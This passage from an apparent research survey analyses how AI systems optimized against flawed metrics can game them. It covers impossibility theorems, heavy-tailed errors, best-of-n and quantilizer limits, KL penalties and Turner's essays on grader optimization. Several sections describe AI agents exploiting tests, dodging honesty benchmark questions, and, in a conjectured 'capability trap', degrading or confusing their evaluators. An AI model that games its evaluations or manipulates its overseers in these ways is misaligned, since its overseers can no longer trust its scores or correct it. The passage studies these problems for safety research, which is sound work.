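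The proof assumes that the metric ignores at least one dimension entirely, which is a stronger condition than having fewer outputs than dimensions. Most real evaluations probably do ignore something people value, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) turns the idea into a check that developers can run before training. They list the dimensions of quality and label each test with the dimensions it covers, and the library flags any dimension with little coverage. If no test covers honesty, honesty gets a risk score of 1, the highest possible. The check can reveal an omission, but it relies on the developers' labels, and a test labelled "honesty" may still measure honesty badly.

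### Capability and pressure in the same model

Wang and Huang treat the budget of effort as a measure of capability, while λ is closer to optimization pressure. The example gives very different results depending on which of them rises. (The first row is a limiting case, since the proposition requires λ to be above 0.)

| Budget | λ | Effort on the measured dimension | Metric | True quality | Ideal quality |
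|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 1.90 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.7% | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 90% | 3.79 | 2.53 | 2.83 |

Quadrupling the budget doubles both the true quality and the ideal, so the agent still falls short by about 11%. Even the ignored dimension doubles, from 0.32 to 0.63. The percentage stays constant because quality is the square root of effort. If quality is ln(1 + effort) instead, with the same weights, the shortfall shrinks from about 15% at a budget of 1 to under 4% at a budget of 100.

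In this model, as long as the metric and λ stay the same, more capability never makes any dimension worse. The agent spreads its effort so that the last unit of effort is worth the same on every dimension it works on. Because returns diminish, an agent with more effort to spend adds some to each of these dimensions. The theorem therefore shows a shortfall from the ideal, but not a collapse as capability rises.

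The agent in the model maximizes λ times the metric plus (1 − λ) times the goal, so raising λ raises the score and lowers true quality. The gap widens with pressure in this sense, but only because of how the model defines the agent. At λ = 0, the agent already divides its effort perfectly. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that training on a flawed metric teaches an agent something useful, which is how true quality would continue to improve. More training also need not raise λ, since Wang and Huang expect training on human feedback to lower it.

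*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reaches a harsher result from different assumptions. It models an agent that pursues only the metric and can take resources from things the metric leaves out. The paper proves that if this process converges, everything left out ends at its lowest possible value. If that value is low enough, people's well-being falls below any level chosen in advance. Skalse and colleagues note that the result requires decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost.

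In Wang and Huang's model, by contrast, a dimension at worst gets no effort and contributes nothing. Which model better fits a safety metric depends on how agents raise their scores. An agent that spends too little effort checking its claims resembles the one in Wang and Huang's model. An agent that lies to score well sacrifices honesty, which is closer to the case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

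### Whether more tools increase the distortion

Under Wang and Huang's Proposition 2, an agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools (50 of 55), but only about 10% with 100 tools (500 of 5,050). In general, coverage falls towards zero as tools are added unless the number of dimensions evaluated grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

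The arithmetic on coverage is sound if the axiom is right. But Wang and Huang also claim that, with enough tools, the distortion exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. This claim relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, for which they cite Proposition 1. Proposition 1 doesn't show this, because it compares an agent with the ideal for one set of dimensions and does not compare systems with different coverage.

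The claim can fail in their own model. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5 and a budget of 1, suppose there are 1,000 equally valued dimensions instead of two, and the metric still covers only one. Coverage falls from 50% to 0.1%, but the shortfall from the ideal also falls, from 11% to 0.2%. The agent puts less than 1% of its effort into the measured dimension and divides the rest equally among the other 999, as people would want. A metric that gave the measured dimension much more weight could cause a large loss, so the outcome depends on the metric's weights as well as its coverage.

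Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on a measured dimension may improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. To test their prediction, they propose giving the same model more tools and checking whether its work gets worse on dimensions that nobody evaluates.

### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

The argument so far assumes that the agent doesn't try to change the evaluation. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some threshold of capability, an agent will start putting effort into making the evaluation less effective, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They call this a move from the "Goodhart regime" to the "Campbell regime". In their account, doing the work is an agent's best option until it becomes so capable that it gains less from further work than from confusing the evaluator.

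A second conjecture follows from the first: just above the threshold, people might be worse off with a more capable agent, because the damage to the evaluation could outweigh the agent's greater ability. Wang and Huang call this a "capability trap". They compare it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. In their version, the agent's aims stay the same while the relative rewards of working and manipulating change.

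Wang and Huang say they have not proved either conjecture. They have not shown in general that the advantage of manipulation over work keeps growing with capability, so there might not be a single threshold. They also assume that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents become more capable, reasoning that more complex work is harder to judge.

Another gap in the argument is that the model behind Proposition 1 gives the agent no reason to degrade the evaluation. When the evaluation stops covering a dimension, the agent loses the reward for work on it. The conjecture requires a confused evaluator to give credit for work the agent hasn't done. Wang and Huang assume that this kind of manipulation benefits the agent more as capability grows, but they do not derive this from their axioms.

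## The view that survival depends on the metric's largest errors

The impossibility theorems show that a metric can diverge from its goal, but not how much damage this does. Other researchers study that question by looking at the size of a metric's errors. They find that some fixed metrics stay useful however hard they are optimized, while others stop helping or do harm, depending largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* presents this analysis as progress on the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, which Yudkowsky had left open.

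### A score made of goal and error

In the simplest model, the metric is the goal plus an error, M = G + X. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the score is 4, the likelihood of each value of G is proportional to e^(−G²/2) × e^(−(4−G)²/2). This is largest at G = 2 and symmetric around it, so the average goal at a score of 4 is 2. At a score of 8 it is 4. More generally, if the goal has variance a and the error has variance b, the average goal at a score of m is m × a/(a + b). High scores therefore overstate the goal on average, but a higher score always means a higher average goal.

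*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to goals and errors that vary together. If their covariance is c, the fraction becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) at high scores. This can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the goal falls as the score rises. But the metric then correlates negatively with the goal even before optimization, and an ordinary check would reveal the problem. As long as goal and error are jointly normal, a metric that works before optimization keeps working however strongly it is optimized.

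Its correlation with the goal still shrinks among the best candidates. These figures are for the equal-variance case:

| Cases selected | Average goal | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls because the scores in the top group are close together while the errors still vary. A developer who looked only at the best candidates might conclude that the metric had stopped working, although stricter selection still increases the goal's value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law.

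### When the error has the heavier tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. With the normal distributions above, which don't have heavy tails, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a goal of 2 and an error of 2 as from a goal of 0 and an error of 4. If the likelihood of each value x is instead proportional to e^(−√x), a score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come from a single value of 100 as from two values of 50. Very high scores then come almost entirely from either the goal or the error, whichever has the heavier tail.

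Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the paper that grew out of the forum post, prove a theorem for each case. Both assume that goal and error are independent, and both treat optimization as keeping only the cases above some score. If the error's tail is heavier than the goal's by a wide enough margin, the average goal among the cases kept returns to its original level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit. (Kwa and colleagues also prove that heavy tails defeat a common penalty for moving far from the starting model.)

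In an invented example of the first theorem, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1. The correlation between metric and goal is 0.96.

| Cases selected | Lowest score accepted | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
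| Top 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 10 | 0.53 |

At a threshold of 1.1, a case with a goal of 1 always passes, while a case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 1.1 and passes once in 1,331 times. At a threshold of 10, the first case needs an error of at least 9 and the second an error of at least 10, so the first is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. Selection at that level therefore picks cases with large errors and hardly distinguishes good cases from bad ones. If the error were normal with the same variance, the average goal among passing cases would approach 1 as the threshold rose.

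El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several such combinations:

| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The metric tracks the goal ever more closely |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Metric and goal become negatively correlated |

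They use the second row to derive a rule of thumb for how strictly to select. With a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, a developer should keep about the top half, and with 0.99, no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In the invented example, a developer following it would stop at the top 30%, although the average value of the goal keeps improving until about the top 8%.

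The turning point can also come very late. In one example with two power laws, the correlation turns negative only when selection reaches about the top one in four million. A developer who tested that metric with best-of-1,000 would not see the reversal.

### Weak, strong and catastrophic

The two papers use the same labels differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify by correlation among the top scorers, so the invented example, in which that correlation turns negative, is a strong Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify by what happens to the goal itself. Under their definitions, the law is benign if the goal still reaches its maximum while the correlation falls to zero, weak if the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The same example is only weak under these definitions, because the average goal ends at 0.5. The later labels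 are more informative about net loss, but "weak" covers both a goal that levels off and one that falls back from a peak, even though the two cases differ in continued gain.

The forum post calls it "catastrophic" when the goal ends where it started. A commenter objected that the starting point isn't very bad, and that an AI company could read the theorem as proof that the worst case does no harm. The authors replied that they meant "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that alignment training with no effect leaves a model no more aligned than before, and that for a superintelligent system an arbitrary outcome might be a global catastrophe.

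A metric that undergoes catastrophic Goodhart fails this report's "continued gain" standard but meets its "no net loss" standard. That is tolerable if the developer only wanted a better chatbot, but much worse if the developer takes the higher score as permission to release a more dangerous model, because the calculation leaves out the harm from that decision.

### Errors that depend on the goal

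The guarantee against net loss depends entirely on the error being independent of the goal. If it is, then for any given error, a minimum score can exclude only the cases with the lowest goal values, so the average goal value can't fall. A review published with the forum post calls the independence assumption implausible. An expert may judge ordinary alignment proposals well, but the usual relation between judgement and quality no longer holds if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The post also lists independence among the assumptions that fail in practice, since ambitious plans probably have both larger effects and larger evaluation errors.

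Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur when the goal's value is low. The goal can't be negative and averages 1 before selection. If the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x², the goal averages about 1/10,000 among cases that score above 100 on the metric. If the chance is 1/x³, it averages about 1/1,000,000. The lighter tail gives the worse result because, when large errors are rarer, the goal must be even lower to produce one. The weight of the tail alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome.

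El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a slightly heavier tail at worse values. The average value of the goal among top scorers then falls without limit. Measuring the metric's bias and variance, the usual summaries of its accuracy, would not reveal the problem.

Reducing a metric's errors can even make it less robust, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose the goal is normal with variance 1 and the error is independent and normal with variance 4. A score of 8 then means an average goal of 1.6, and higher scores mean more. Now remove the error from every case whose goal is above 1 or below −1. The metric is more accurate than before, but a score of 8 now comes almost always from an ordinary case with a huge error, because such errors are far more common than a goal of 8.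 However strict the selection, the average goal only approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the ordinary cases a high threshold favours those with goals close to 1.)

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how dependent errors might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the metric underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings often produces heavy tails, though they don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence.

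### Metrics with a maximum score

For a metric with a maximum score, such as MASK's, what matters is how often exploits and real solutions reach it. Let p be the probability that a sample is a real solution with full marks, and q the probability that it is an exploit with full marks. If the developer breaks ties at random, a selected sample with full marks is an exploit with probability q/(p + q). Here q is one in a million throughout:

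| Probability of a real solution (p) | Share of exploits among full marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in ten million | 91% |

Exploits therefore make up a larger share of full scores on harder tasks, even if they become no more common, and they account for every full score on an impossible task, where p is zero.

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how likely the draws are to include a sample with full marks. In the last row, 1,000 draws include one about 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, best-of-1,000 returns the best of the lower-scoring answers, which may be honest partial work. Ten million draws almost always include a sample with full marks, and the one returned is an exploit 91% of the time.

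Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured these shares for programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had language models write programs until one passed the unit tests of a standard benchmark, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. Most programs that passed only the first set had ordinary bugs that its tests missed, so they fit the definition of an exploit without any intent to cheat. Drawing more samples can't reduce the share of bad programs among those that pass, so some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

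Across a whole benchmark, more attempts can increase the share of passing programs that are bad. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct program on half the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half, and a 0.1% chance of producing a bad program that passes on any task. After one attempt at each task, about 0.4% of the passing programs are bad. With unlimited attempts, the share rises to 25%, because the extra attempts go to the hard tasks, where half of all passes are bad. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for bad programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. If a bad program does four times as much harm as a good one does good, submitting a passing program does more harm than good on average once the share of bad ones exceeds 20%.

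Greater capability can raise both p and q, so the share of exploits can move either way. In the first row of the table, that share is 0.1%. A model that multiplies p by 100 and q by 10 cuts it to 0.01%, while one that multiplies p by 10 and q by 100 raises it to 1%. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller shares of bad programs, which suggests that p rose faster than q. But their tasks were simple, and the bad programs were mostly accidental. Skill that helps a model avoid bugs can also help it deliberately find flaws in the tests.

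A maximum score that honest work rarely reaches has the same effect as a hard task. A model that answers each of MASK's 1,000 public items honestly 99% of the time and otherwise lies has about a one in 23,000 chance of a perfect score, if its lapses are independent. A model that evades every question gets a perfect score every time. A perfect score would therefore more likely come from an evader, unless evaders were at least 23,000 times rarer among the candidates than the mostly honest models.

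Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart in their model, but limiting the score can create new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards stop at a fixed amount gets the same reward however large a gain or loss is beyond that point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that, because the error is the metric minus the goal, disastrous outcomes can make the error enormous even when the metric never exceeds 100%. The heaviness of the error's tail then depends on how bad the outcomes can get, which changing the scoring scale cannot alter.

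### Whether developers can know the tail in advance

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of two publicly available reward models, the learned scorers that developers use in training. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 passages from a chatbot as well. The scores for the chatbot's passages were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found little. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

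This is weak evidence about rare exploits. If one passage in a million were an exploit, a sample of 16,000 would have less than a 2% chance of containing one, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The experiment also measured the scores, not the errors, because measuring the errors would require knowing the goal. Kwa and colleagues also note that light-tailed, independent errors should allow unlimited improvement, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimizing a learned scorer eventually made outputs worse. They think this is most likely because the errors depend on the goal, though the scorers in that study may instead have had heavier tails. If the errors do depend on the goal, a developer could measure a tail correctly and still predict the wrong outcome.

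To measure a metric's errors, developers need a better measurement of the goal. Stroebl and colleagues used hidden tests for this, and they note that they would not have seen the bad programs if the same tests had served as both filter and benchmark. There is no similarly easy second test for honesty. The MASK researchers checked 150 examples by hand, and even if a sample of that size contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 2%. To show with 95% confidence that an exploit is rarer than one in a million, researchers would have to check about three million examples without finding one.

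*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that developers cannot determine the point at which a metric will fail before they optimize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a metric under the selection pressure it will face. This works when the metric is used to choose among a few hundred outputs, since a developer can run the selection and inspect the winners. It helps much less when the optimization itself is dangerous, or when people can no longer tell a good output from one that exploits the metric.

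Developers can also try to make the tail lighter instead of measuring it. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics of the same goal. A single huge error still dominates an average, but the median of three metrics is far too high only if at least two of them are. If each metric has a one-in-a-million chance of such an error and the errors are independent, the median's chance is about three in a trillion. But three AI judges trained on similar data may share blind spots, and the median would then offer little protection.

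A favourable measurement can also go out of date, since a stronger model may produce the same exploit far more often. The forum post's model leaves this out because it treats optimization as selection from a fixed set of possibilities, and the post includes the caveat that training is not simply selection.

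## The reply that optimization can be limited

No developer optimizes a metric without limit. Developers decide how many samples to draw, how long to train a model and how far it may move from its original behaviour, and the metric only has to survive that much optimization. If one sample in a million is an exploit, a developer who draws at most 1,000 samples per selection can use the flawed metric and accept a risk of about one in a thousand each time.

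Developers also choose what the metric is used for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, considers AI systems that rely on a helper model, such as a learned scorer. A system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal or if the system understands its own situation, and less likely to if it is trained towards a goal largely independent of the helper. The likelihood also depends on the system's ability, including the computing power it can spend on finding an exploit. Developers can set the training signal and the computing budget, but they have less control over what a more capable system understands.

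### Stopping before the turning point

The simplest limits are to draw fewer samples or stop training early. A worked example by Wahi shows what they can achieve. A model has five possible answers. Half the time it gives a worthless one, and 16% of the time it gives the best one, which has a true quality of 0.9. The metric's highest scores go to two poor answers that together appear 4% of the time. Best-of-n sampling then has these effects:

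| Draws | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 nats |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.2 nats |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 nats |

A developer can more than double the true quality by stopping at eight draws, even with a metric that would ruin the output at 1,000. The score doesn't show when to stop, because it rises throughout. Wahi points out that quality can start to fall before the score levels off, so a stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality. If developers keep using that evidence to decide when to stop, they gradually optimize against it as well.

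The last column is the ceiling ln n − (n−1)/n, which grows so slowly that heavy selection can look mild. A thousandfold increase in draws adds about 7 nats to the ceiling but can make an exploit a thousand times as frequent, because best-of-n can make a rare output up to n times as common.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits this multiplication directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with the example of an AI assigned to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks ordinary behaviour by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The ordinary behaviour might come from human demonstrations or from a model's usual outputs.

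*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the guarantee that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. The table below applies this to a one-in-a-million exploit, assuming true quality is normally distributed and the metric ranks everything except the exploit correctly.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average quality without the exploit, in standard deviations above ordinary | Chance of the exploit, at most |
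|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.9 | 100% |

These figures are a good argument for limited optimization. Keeping the top 1% gives more than half the improvement of keeping the top millionth, with one ten-thousandth of the risk.

Best-of-100 has the same hundredfold cap as a quantilizer with q = 1%, but its choice ranks lower on average, at the 99.0th percentile of ordinary behaviour compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. No method with that cap can achieve a higher average score than the quantilizer.

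The guarantee also covers harm that the metric doesn't measure. If ordinary behaviour causes an average hidden harm of k, a quantilizer causes at most k/q on average. With k = 0.1, the limit is 1 at q = 10% and 10 at q = 1%. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee when the hidden effects can only be harmful.

### Many decisions

A risk of one in ten thousand per decision adds up when a system makes thousands of decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions at q = 1%, the chance of at least one exploit can be as high as 63%. Without selection, it would be about 1%. To hold the chance below 10%, a developer would have to keep roughly the top 10% at each decision instead of the top 1%. To hold it to 1%, the developer could hardly select at all.

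Repeated selection is riskier still if a harmful outcome takes several unusual steps. Suppose it takes two, each with an ordinary probability of one in a million, so that both occur once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately at q = 1% can make each step 100 times as likely, and the pair 10,000 times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole plan limits the increase to a factor of 100, but gives up the benefit of selecting at every step.

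### When the guarantee holds

Carey shows that the guarantee depends on an upper limit to an action's unmeasured benefits. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm, so their unmeasured effects average zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the metric, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks only harmful actions. If neither the good nor the harm has a limit, the possible loss has none either, and only imitating ordinary behaviour keeps a guarantee. If harm has a limit but benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

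Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the metric can be exploited. A car scores for being further to the right instead of for reaching the finish line, a hopping robot scores for leaning forward, and a pinball player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Agents trained to maximize the metric exploited it on all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

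The guarantee covers only one of the three tasks, pinball. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, because they learned from a limited set of demonstrations. For example, the top 1% of the 3,835 demonstrations for the hopping robot is only about 38. These small experiments provide little evidence about language models. In a reply to readers of the Forethought newsletter, someone who helped write a separate proposal for making AIs averse to risk said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

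### What a KL penalty leaves open

Developers more often limit training with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the score a multiple of the trained model's divergence from the starting model. Training then favours moving away from the starting behaviour only if the gain in score exceeds the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if the metric's errors have a heavy tail.

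The divergence is an average, so a policy can make an extremely rare output vastly more common at little cost, provided that the output remains fairly rare. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³ and the error is independent of the goal. Two policies that seek out large errors illustrate the problem:

| Errors sought | Ordinary frequency | New frequency | KL divergence | Rise in average score |
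|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 0.22 nats | 15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.1% | 0.04 nats | 1,500 |

The second policy raises the score a hundred times as much as the first, with a smaller divergence. Even a penalty of 1,000 points per nat would reduce its gain by only about 40 points. Under both policies the goal stays at its original average, despite the higher score. With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, by contrast, raising the average error by 15 would take a divergence of at least 112.5 nats, and a modest penalty would prevent it.

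A quantilizer does not have this weakness, because it limits how much more likely each output can become, rather than limiting the average change. At q = 1%, errors above 1,000 would still occur at most once in ten billion decisions. Carey similarly warns that some algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of optimization and imitation can have unlimited losses.

Kwa and colleagues showed that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Their result also requires scores with no maximum. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty is 0.2 points per nat, the policy with the best penalized score makes no output more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the base policy does. Capping the score and adding a KL penalty therefore gives much the same protection as a quantilizer, at least if training reaches that best policy.

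Wahi gives a general formula for limited errors. If the error always lies within a range of width M, moving d nats can increase the metric's overstatement of quality by at most M√(d/2). For a range of 100 points, moving 0.02 nats can add at most 10 points. At 2 nats, which best-of-20 may already reach, the limit is the full 100 points, so the formula rules nothing out. It is therefore of little use for the amounts of optimization developers commonly apply, although caps on individual outputs remain informative.

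### Distance and direction

Staying close to the starting point helps only if the metric is reliable there. In a counterexample from Wahi's September 2026 paper, three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, but the metric scores the second 1 and the others 0, so it initially overstates average quality by 0.33. A policy that moves 0.280 nats by favouring the first answer reduces the overstatement to 0.15. A policy that moves only 0.013 nats, towards the second answer, raises it to 0.40. Distance alone is therefore not enough to rank methods by vulnerability.

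The example with five answers shows the same thing about true quality. For the same model, Wahi also considers a second metric that gives its top score to the worthless answer the model already produces half the time. Best-of-2 raises average true quality from 0.31 to 0.48 under the first metric but cuts it to 0.18 under the second, even though the ceiling on the divergence is 0.19 nats in both cases.

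This is a real limitation, but a careful developer can detect it. An error that affects half of a model's ordinary answers will appear in the first few anyone checks. Rare exploits are harder to find in advance, and a cap on how much more common each output can become does help with those.

Limits on something other than behaviour are less dependable. Some developers improve an AI system by revising its written instructions, and they may restrict the number of edits. Wahi notes that a one-line change can alter behaviour substantially, while a long one may do very little. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised the system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

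### Agents that don't search for high grades

Limits on sampling and training do not stop an agent from searching for high scores on its own. Alex Turner argues that developers don't have to build such agents. In essays from 2022, he criticizes designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part aims only for a high grade. Such an agent has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader, even if the task is as simple as picking flowers. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

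He illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first child wants his mother to think he is working hard. As he becomes cleverer, he learns what sways her and eventually looks for ways to get a high rating without doing any work. The second child wants to work hard. He may misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that would deceive him, since he would get less work done by following them.

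On this view, agents look for flaws in a grader because of one particular design, and intelligence does not require it. The second child still compares plans and picks one that seems good, but he considers only a few and is not aiming for a high rating. Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse still affects such an agent to some degree, and that other people could deliberately mislead it. He claims that the agent would try to avoid large errors in its own judgement.

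Critics in the discussion asked how the second child comes to have the right values. Training might instead produce a child who values difficulty and keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. Similarly, if developers want an AI that values diamonds but sometimes reward it by mistake for pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability. The AI's judgement would then be wrong even though the AI had no wish to fool it.

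Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect. Two people who love diamonds but prefer different colours would both make diamonds, and someone who loses one small part of their liking for sweets still likes sweets. The critics agreed that a missing part may do little damage, but worried about values directed at the wrong thing. Turner's argument doesn't settle this, because he accepts that developers may use a grader in training to instil the values, and errors in that grader can still affect what the agent comes to want.

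Another objection was that an agent that searches less will lose to one that searches more, for example when systems with equal resources compete economically. Turner thinks the agent that searches less will do better, because an agent that considers every possible plan wastes computing power and has to defend its judgement against the worst of them. The critic answered that people search in the limited way Turner describes and still fall for scams and join cults. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and might therefore run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that people are vulnerable in this way and said he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

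Relying on an agent's values to protect a safety metric is also circular. An agent that values honesty has no reason to game an honesty benchmark, so its score should be informative. But developers use the benchmark to find out whether the agent values honesty, so they can't assume that it does when they interpret the score. The agent's values don't protect a metric during training either, because training strengthens whatever raises the score before the agent has settled values.

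### Setting the limit and paying for it

*Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin. But it also argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and if so, developers cannot know whether the margin is large enough.

Developers can find the turning point by trial and error when failures do little harm and are easy to see, as when a chatbot becomes too wordy. But if a model becomes better at misleading the people who inspect it, the results will seem to improve.

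A quantilizer avoids part of the problem, since its guarantee doesn't depend on where the turning point is. Developers need to know only the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour. Even that is hard to estimate if most of the harm comes from rare disasters. Suppose one ordinary action in a million does a million units of harm and the rest do none, so the average is 1. A sample of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing no disasters, in which case developers would estimate the average as zero. At q = 1%, the quantilizer's actions could actually do as much as 100 units of harm on average.

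Developers also have to reconsider the limit for each new model, because the guarantee is relative to what that model ordinarily does. If a stronger model produces an exploit once in a thousand outputs instead of once in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% may choose it up to 10% of the time, so the same setting permits a thousand times as much risk.

Limited optimization also gives up some capability, because the cap on exploits applies equally to good solutions. How much it gives up depends on the task. If a model produces a real solution once in a thousand outputs and an exploit once in a million, keeping the top 0.1% can return mostly real solutions, with at most a 0.1% chance of the exploit. If each appears once in a million outputs, any setting strict enough to make the solution common could make the exploit just as common. If the solution appears once in a billion outputs, a quantilizer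 with q = 1% will produce it at most once in ten million decisions.

The reply therefore holds for tasks that a model already does well some of the time. Limited optimization of a flawed metric can keep producing gains on these tasks, provided that exploits are much rarer than good solutions and the number of decisions is limited. This doesn't guarantee that the metric ranks policies correctly, since Skalse and colleagues' theorem also applies to policies close to the starting one. The reply is weakest for problems that existing models almost never solve, because developers then need training to make very rare behaviour common.

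Honesty may be one of the easier cases, because models often answer honestly already and developers might need only light selection to make them do so more often. But limiting how hard developers optimize the honesty metric doesn't limit the rest of training. If they also train the model hard on difficult tasks, that training can change its behaviour much more, and can lead it into situations where nobody has tested the metric.

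## The reply that metrics can be revised or kept hidden

If a model learns to dodge MASK's questions, the benchmark's designers can start counting a dodge as a failure. On this view, measurement can survive the failure of any single metric, as long as a better one replaces it in time. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because developers need only a metric that stays valid under the optimizer they actually have. They are more likely to find one if they can first observe what that optimizer does.

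Developers can retrain the metric on the behaviour that optimization produces, hide or rotate the test data, or build an evaluator that becomes more capable as the optimizer does.

### Retraining the metric on what optimization produced

A learned scorer goes wrong partly because training against it leads a model to produce outputs unlike any the scorer learned from. Developers can respond by repeatedly collecting human judgements on the model's latest outputs, retraining the scorer on them, and training the model against the new scorer.

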